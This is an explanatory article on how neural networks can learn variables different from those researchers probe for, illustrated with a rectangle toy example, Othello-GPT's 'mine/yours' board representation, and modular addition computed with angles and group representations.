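# When Neural Networks Represent a Domain in Different Variables than Researchers Expect

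## Representations, probes and the choice of variables

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Instead of a programmer writing the weights by hand, a training procedure adjusts them gradually until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text or the next move in a game. The trained network often works very well, but training produces no explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to find one by examining what the network computes between its input and its output.

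Researchers usually start from variables they already have names for. They look for whether a language model represents the truth of a sentence, or whether a game-playing network represents the colour of the disc on a given square. A human-chosen variable is a property that researchers name in advance and then look for in this way. A learned variable is a quantity that the network itself computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it, and it can differ from the human-chosen one. In several well-studied networks, researchers found only a weak trace of the variable they were looking for, and it later turned out that the network had learned a different one that served its task as well or better.

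*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of working. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher proposes a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher takes the network apart and then tries to work out what each part does. Concept-based work is relatively simple, but it can find only concepts that somebody has defined well enough to label data with.

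### Probes and interventions

A network processes an input layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called its activations. A layer that outputs a thousand numbers produces a vector, or a point in a thousand-dimensional space. In layers that apply a non-linear function to each entry of the vector separately, the entries are called neurons.

To find out whether the activations contain a human-chosen variable, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, labels each input with the right value, and trains a small separate model, a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. A linear probe is a weighted sum,

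ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b,

where a₁ to a_d are the activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a yes-or-no variable one takes the sign of the result. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, typically with one or two hidden layers, that does the same job.

A probe has to be simple for its success to mean much. An unrestricted probe could recover from the activations almost anything the input determines, so its success would only reflect the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore add a comparison: if an equally simple function of the raw input also gives the variable, the network did not have to learn it. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding a linear map inside a language model is not, on its own, evidence that the network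 learned it.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued about what it takes for an inner state to represent something. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the positions by four possible requirements: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that the rest of the system can use its format, and that the system does use it. The loosest view requires only the first, so a person's heart rate represents excitement because the two are correlated. Signals leaving the retina carry information about the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. Baker and colleagues also warn that a given type of decoder can miss information that is present in another format.

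A successful probe shows that a researcher can decode the variable from the activations, but does not show that the network uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates these two claims. Researchers usually check whether the network uses a variable with an intervention, in which they change the activations, run the rest of the network, and compare the new output with what the hypothesis predicts. Steering is an intervention that adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations, a′ = a + αv. For example, when researchers strengthened a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet associated with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began writing about the bridge.

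### One rectangle, two sets of variables

Take a rectangle 6 wide and 2 high. Its area is 12 and its proportion, width divided by height, is 3. A system that stores 12 and 3 instead of 6 and 2 has lost nothing, since

width = √(area × proportion) = √36 = 6,

height = √(area ÷ proportion) = √4 = 2.

Going from one pair to the other is a change of variables: different quantities describe the same information.

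Suppose a small network has two activations, area and proportion, and a researcher who thinks of rectangles in terms of width trains a linear probe for width. The probe needs fixed numbers p, q and c such that width = p × area + q × proportion + c for every rectangle. No such numbers exist, even if we consider only squares. Every square has proportion 1, so only the area term changes between squares. From the 1-by-1 to the 2-by-2 square, the width grows by 1 and the area by 3, so p must be 1/3, but from the 2-by-2 to the 3-by-3 square, the width grows by 1 and the area by 5, so p must be 1/5.

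A probe that fails in general can still look accurate on a narrow set of inputs. For rectangles close to 6 by 2, the weighted sum area/4 + proportion estimates width very well. It is exact at 6 by 2, and it gives 6.31 for a rectangle 6.3 wide and 2.1 high. For a 10-by-10 square, however, it gives 26. The probe's score depends on which rectangles are in the test set as well as on the network. This is one reason Lee and colleagues want every claim about a linear representation to specify the model, the place in the model, the variable and the set of inputs.

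Taking logarithms solves this problem. Since log width = ½ log area + ½ log proportion, a linear probe on the logarithms recovers log width exactly. A non-linear probe on the original activations could also learn the square-root formula or an approximation of it. The researcher would then correctly conclude that the width is present, but still not know that the network holds area and proportion.

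Steering has the same problem, because no single vector makes every rectangle wider by 3 while keeping its height fixed. Widening the 6-by-2 rectangle by 3 means adding 6 to its area and 1.5 to its proportion, while widening a 4-by-4 square by 3 means adding 12 and 0.75. With the logarithms of area and proportion, though, adding log 1.5 to both makes any rectangle 50% wider without changing its height.

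### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction or region in activation space that stands for one learned variable. Usage in the literature is looser than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and did not attach themselves firmly to any. Their paper did fix the idea on which most current methods rest, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features as directions. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, …, the activations are the sum

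a = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + ….

Much of the evidence that popularized the idea that networks represent features linearly came from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". For example, the rectangle network's representation is perfectly linear in area and proportion but not in width and height.

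Researchers disagree about how much the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version for particular models. For instance, one kind of recurrent network stores the position of an item in a sequence in concentric layers. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't claim that any particular feature is linear, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) relaxed the definition to require only that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature means a longer vector. A feature may then take up several dimensions and form a manifold, a curve or curved surface along which a quantity varies smoothly.

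A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, but far more than d features may be useful to a network. One proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even if the neighbour's feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial inputs and rebuild them. When the features were always active, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more, and a non-linear step at the output removed the small false readings.

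Researchers try to undo this packing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they train on the activations of the network they are studying. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the directions d form a learned dictionary. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and having many active entries. It uses no labels, so researchers look afterwards at the inputs that activate an entry and try to work out what it represents. Anthropic trained one SAE that resolved 13 million features, and its researchers estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many.

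In the autumn of 2026 several researchers questioned whether networks need this untangling. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. This debate is about where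 to look for learned variables. Even if each neuron had one main job, a network could still divide the world differently from the people studying it.

### How a network's variables can differ from the analyst's

The rectangle is the mildest case, because both descriptions contain the same information and a formula converts one into the other. The standard real example is a network trained to play the board game Othello. A linear probe reads the discs from this network far better when they are labelled "mine" and "yours" than when they are labelled black and white.

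A network may also represent the analyst's variable but divide it at different boundaries, or into larger or smaller pieces. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. SAEs show a similar pattern. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a cat feature that splits into Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon features in a larger dictionary. Researchers disagree about whether this splitting is a fault. An analyst who wants one unit for "cat" will find it only in the smaller dictionary, though both may separate cats from everything else.

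Other variables have no human name. Sharkey and colleagues reason that a network that outperforms human-designed tools in some science probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know, and they mention protein structure prediction. However, we can infer little about a variable from its lack of a name. A network that predicts how far a plank sags under a weight would benefit from computing the plank's width times the cube of its thickness. Engineers call this quantity, up to a constant factor, the second moment of area. Most people have no name for it and would need a while to see why it is the right thing to compute.

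Finally, a network may use many local rules instead of a single variable. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They suspect that many networks combine a real model of the situation with brittle heuristics that each work for a limited range of inputs. In such a network, a learned variable explains part of the behaviour, and the rest has no short description.

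A linear probe could perform poorly in any of these situations, or because the network doesn't represent the relevant information at all.

### Three tests of validity

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find millions of unfamiliar features, some of which are almost certainly artifacts of the method or the data. Researchers can judge whether a feature is an artifact by testing whether it supports accurate predictions, whether the network uses it, and whether it holds on new inputs. These tests are better evidence than whether people have a word for the feature.

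A predictive description of a variable should let someone who has not seen the activations say which inputs will make it high. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a language model and gave them to a second model, which could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, but in a harder version of the test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations word by word, and the simulation repaired 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron.

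Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by intervening on it. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. Human readers judged the network's text to be negative when researchers held that neuron at zero, and positive when they held it at one. The neuron did not determine which character came next, so sentiment only partly explained the computation. Li and colleagues call a variable causally complete if it fully determines the output. They think researchers may find such variables in small synthetic tasks but are unlikely to find them in a system like ChatGPT.

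Testing a probe on new inputs matters because activation space has so many dimensions that the probe can easily fit a coincidence. Sharkey and colleagues recommend test data that differ from the training data in ways relevant to the task. Word arithmetic, such as that relating "king" to "queen", can perform much worse on a broader test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in its original tests but fewer than 30% in a larger benchmark. The gender direction may well be real, but it was a mistake to expect word relations in general to have such directions. In the rectangle network, area/4 + proportion similarly fails once the rectangles stop resembling 6 by 2, while √(area × proportion) gives the right width for all of them.

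## Othello: the board seen from the player to move

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a single move can change squares on the far side of the board.

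Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a network that learns only to continue sequences also forms a model of whatever produces them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one per square outside the centre, and the data didn't include the board, the colours or the rules. The network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. It only had to predict legal moves, not good ones. Most later work examines the version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

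On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network cannot have done this just by memorising games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

### A board that only non-linear probes could read

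Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they mislabelled in an untrained network. Non-linear probes mislabelled only 1.7% in the best layer. But they mislabelled more than 25% in the untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, so they were not simply working out the board from the moves by themselves.

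To check whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.23 to 0.22. It worked about as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where mistakes fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Edits based on the linear probes led to more mistakes than no edit. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

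This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, but researchers disagreed about whether it was one. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts a discussion between the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper. Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was combining simpler variables that the network represented linearly. Wattenberg thought the representation really was non-linear.

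### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda settled the question in about 20 hours, starting from single neurons. Some of them fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 fired on odd moves, when black plays, if square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even moves, when white plays, it fired if D1 was black and E2 was white. The colours are reversed, but in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one belonging to the player about to move. C0 is on the same diagonal (Nanda numbers the rows from 0), so if it is empty, the player can legally move there.

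Nanda next trained one linear probe for colour on odd moves only and another on even moves only. Each was almost perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. A single probe for all moves has to use one direction for both, and the two directions cancel out.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically by labelling each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer. Linear probes trained on the same network with black, white and empty as the labels reached about 75%. The linear probes for mine and yours were also more accurate than the non-linear probes for colour, which reached 98.7%.

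There are four cases for a square with a disc on it:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

A disc is white when exactly one of two statements is true: "black is to move" and "the disc is mine". Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or, and no weighted sum can compute it. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for colour computes αm + βt + γ, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

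α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0,

and adding them gives γ > 0. The two white cases require

α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0,

and adding those gives γ < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both.

A weighted sum could still get three of the four cases right. But the usual training objective for probes penalises confident mistakes heavily, and when the four cases are equally common, the lowest penalty comes from setting the weights to zero and giving black and white even odds. This accounts for the 75%. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, and emptiness is easy to read because a disc never leaves the board. If a probe gets the empty half right and guesses the colour of the rest by coin flip, its accuracy is

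0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The original linear probes did slightly better than this, with up to about 80% accuracy. A non-linear probe can compute the exclusive-or, and Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes did so by combining whose turn it was with who owned the disc.

As with the rectangle, the two descriptions contain the same information if we know whose turn it is, but the network's is simpler for this task. A move is legal if its square is empty, the next one or more squares in some direction are "yours", and the square after them is "mine". The board has 960 such patterns, counting every starting square outside the centre, every direction and every length. Each pattern would need two versions if described in black and white, one for each player. Human players have less reason to use the network's description, because each plays the same colour all game, while the network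 predicts moves for both.

Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same lesson.

### Changing the board with one vector

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. Across 1,000 test cases, they counted the illegal moves the model predicted plus the legal moves it missed, as in the original study. Without any edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged by the altered board. The original study's non-linear edit reduced this to 0.12, and adding the direction reduced it to 0.10.

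Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same gap, with probes about 75% accurate for colour and 99.5% for ownership. They also found places where a probe could read the board but the network did not use it. Editing the board in only one of the last two layers did not affect the predicted moves, although probes there were about as accurate as anywhere. Presumably the network had already used the board by then. A single-layer network also represented the board linearly, and about 95% of its moves were legal, but editing its board did not change its moves as expected.

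"Mine, yours or empty" may not be the final description of the network's variables either. A linear probe learns a separate direction for each of the three labels on each of the 64 squares, 192 in all, without assuming any relation between them. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with one vector for each square and one for each label, combined by multiplication. This probe used just over half as many parameters and still labelled 99% of squares correctly. Its square vectors also partly reproduced the layout of the board. Roughly 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to squares next to it. Edits based on this probe worked nearly perfectly. However, the researchers do not claim that the network keeps squares and labels apart, and they point out that one has to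 know what structure to look for before training such a probe.

### Flipped discs and late positions

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could detect these flips with an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100 (F1 balances missed flips against false alarms). They called this feature unexpected, since a list of who owns each square already determines the legal moves. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had not flipped, and the average number of mistakes fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit worked less well than changing the owner directly, but it shows that the network uses the feature.

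They also found that the board does not explain everything the network does. If the network first computed the board and then used it to find legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But in many positions from about move 30 on, the correct moves appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained even when the researchers required only 90% of the 64 squares to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

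Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. But editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 reduced mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board in these positions. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves. Or it may make a rough prediction in early layers and use the board to refine it later.

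The network is also least reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% in the original study counts only the network's top choice, so the two figures are compatible.

### Many local rules

At every point in the game, Othello-GPT has a few steps in which to work out the board from the list of moves. It cannot store the board and update it after each move, as a programmer would, because 59 moves would require 59 updates in a row and the network has only eight layers.

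Empty squares are easy for the network to identify. A transformer has components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones. Heads in the first layer pass on which moves the players have made, and from their output Nanda and colleagues could tell with 98.9% accuracy whether a square was empty. Ownership is much harder to work out, since a disc can flip many times. Nanda's and Hazineh's teams both found some heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Some of the computation at each move also seems to help with later predictions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a smaller Othello network trained "myopically", so that the computation at each move served only the next prediction. It represented the board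 much less well, but it was also worse at the task, which makes the comparison less clear.

Many of the remaining steps look like local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, a neuron in layer 1 shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a reasonable heuristic, because the move on A4 must have trapped something and there is a line of discs next to it. If the trapped discs were in another direction, other parts of the network have to correct the error. Probe accuracy for ownership rises gradually through the layers, from 90.9% to 99.6%, as one would expect if the network starts with rough estimates and improves them.

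Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. The questions were about who owns a square, what the last move was and which discs it flipped, and each tree was at most four questions deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed these neurons.

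A more specific test gave a weaker result. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons whose trees responded to one of the patterns and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. Excluding the 16 central squares, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where the other pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But because the move kept at least 1% of its probability in more than nine out of ten positions, the researchers infer that there are other mechanisms they haven't found.

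Some researchers have concluded from such findings that Othello-GPT is mostly a collection of heuristics. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues instead cite it as an example of a network that combines a real model with heuristics.

There are several reasons not to conclude more than that. First, local rules are not always heuristics. A network without loops has to check each of the 960 patterns for legal moves separately, so a layer with neurons for individual patterns is applying the rules of Othello. "Heuristic" better describes neurons like the one for A4, which help compute the board and are sometimes wrong. Second, a tree limited to four questions can find only short rules, so the study doesn't show what the other 55% of neurons in layer 5 do. They may follow longer rules or work only in groups. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of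 ownership from one move to later ones, and these circuits are not local rules.

However the network computes the board, it seems to store the result in one place. Singh and colleagues removed the two directions that a linear probe uses for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. If the rules had produced many separate partial boards, the new probe should have detected traces of them, though it could have missed a copy stored in a non-linear form.

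### Other networks and other versions of the game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much larger ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an illegal move as its top choice less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, the models made errors in about 3% to 6% of cases. Pretraining on language did not generally help.

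Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations by fitting a linear map from one model to another, and found average similarities of 73% to 97% for models trained on random games. They see this as stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than probes can give. But these models had learned from only 20,000 games, and on random games their top choice was illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so what they shared was not yet accurate knowledge of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard did not compare "mine" and "yours" with black and white, so Hazineh and colleagues' work remains the more direct replication of the relabelling.

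The training data matter a great deal. The version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes mislabelled at least 9.4% of board squares. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that a network trained on real games usually treats different openings differently even when they lead to the same board, while one trained on random games usually treats them alike.

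Whether editing works also depends on the rules of the game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) tested Othello variants with simpler rules. Under the standard rules, every editing method worked, even on boards that no game could reach. In a variant with simpler placement rules and no flipping, a single probe could still read the board at every move, but steering with the probe's directions failed. Another method could change single discs, but only when the researchers fitted it to one particular move of the game.

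## Arithmetic: numbers represented as angles

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Researchers like the task because the whole table of questions and answers is small and mathematicians understand it completely.

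In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, encoded as a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

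Nanda and colleagues found that such a network represents numbers as angles. One might expect it to represent them as quantities instead, add them, and correct the total when it passes 112.

### Adding by rotation

The network first turns each number a into several angles, 2πka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. As a increases from 0 to p − 1, the point goes around the circle k times. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

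It then adds the angles for a and b. The cosine and sine of a sum follow from the separate cosines and sines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The network therefore has to multiply some of its activations together, which its attention heads and neurons do approximately. It needs no correction for wrapping around, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly

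Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

though it weights some frequencies more than others. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. For a wrong answer, the cosines at different frequencies partly cancel.

Take 9 + 5 modulo 12. At frequency 1, each step on the clock is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. At frequency 5, each step is 150°. After dropping full turns, 9 is again at 270° and 5 is at 30°. The sum is 300°, and this is also where frequency 5 puts 2. The candidates score as follows:

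| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the scores for 1 and 3 are almost as high as the score for 2. Adding the second frequency puts the score for 2 a full point above the next-highest scores.

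In the real network, a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with this sum, the network's error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The researchers also tracked the frequencies during training and found that the mechanism grew gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which happened as training removed the memorised answers.

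A linear probe for the size of a number would find almost nothing in these angles. For an embedding containing only circles at the five frequencies, the best weighted sum of the cosines and sines explains about 0.6% of the variance in the number. No information is missing, because any one of the circles gives each of the 113 numbers its own position. As with the rectangle stored as area and proportion, the probe fails because it tests for the wrong variables.

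### Clock or pizza

Researchers have since changed their description of the mechanism several times. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza, in which the network adds the two points on the circle instead of the two angles. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction of their average angle, and it is closer to the centre when the points are further apart.

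On the clock face at frequency 1, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210°, halfway out from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 6, which also add up to 2, is at the same angle but further out. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the opposite side, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, like two opposite slices of a pizza, and later parts of the network only need to identify the line. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network then has to rely on another frequency. At frequency 2, for example, 10 and 4 are both at 240°.

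Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers with ordinary learned attention learned the "clock" algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention learned the "pizza" algorithm. This seemed to be evidence that networks can learn quite different algorithms from the same data.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree, concluding that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's values just before the non-linear step. In both kinds of transformer, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc, as the pizza account predicts. This was true even of a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Another design, which reads the two input numbers through separate weights, gave a torus (the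 surface of a doughnut), on which each position encodes both numbers. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

This does not overturn the scoring formula. It changes where the angles are added: in the neurons, after attention has only combined the points.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how neurons can do this in a network without attention. Each neuron applies a wave of a single frequency to both numbers, adds the two values and passes the sum through a non-linear step. If that step is squaring, the result contains products of cosines, which include the cosine of a + b − c that the network needs, along with noise that depends on where the neuron's wave starts. The neurons' starting points are spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds up their contributions.

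One unwanted factor, cos²(πk(a − b)/p), does not cancel. It weakens the signal when a and b are far apart on the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. Expanding the product gives scores with a main peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer, 3, scores highest, but 11 and 18 also get raised scores.

The two algorithms are easy to confuse. In a test in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial scores from a pure pizza, and the pizza formula did equally well on scores from a pure clock. A better measure is how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. This dependence was even weaker in the paper's trained networks than in the clock of Zhong and colleagues, which makes the trained networks more clock-like. But these networks use separate weights for the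 two numbers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found almost no such dependence in networks of that design, so the two results are compatible.

### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards are another. Doing one shuffle and then a second has the same effect as a single shuffle, and the result can depend on the order.

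Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine shuffles and proposed that they do it by multiplying matrices. In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

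ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹.

The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the earlier formula is a special case. In the main network for five cards, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into cosets. For example, sorting the 120 shuffles by which card ends up in the last position gives five cosets of 24. A neuron receives one number that depends on the coset of the first shuffle and another that depends on the coset of the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle puts a particular card in a particular position,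 so if the neuron fires, that card is not there. The 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any shuffle.

Across 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. The networks' non-linear step sets negative numbers to zero, so a neuron doesn't respond when its two inputs add up to less than zero. If the account is right, taking the absolute value instead should help, and it reduced the average error from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

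Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the neurons' values come from a representation and are also constant on cosets. The representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors, which for four cards can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron measures how far one of the permuted vectors points in a fixed direction. Its value is constant on cosets because every shuffle that moves the vector to the same corner gives the same value. This also explains why networks for five cards learn one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, and the other needs 10² = 100.

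Wu and colleagues applied a stricter test than their predecessors by turning the explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks but nothing useful for about half, and many of those networks turned out to deviate from the explanation. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe. The results were broadly similar, so an intervention can come out as predicted even when the explanation behind it is wrong or incomplete.

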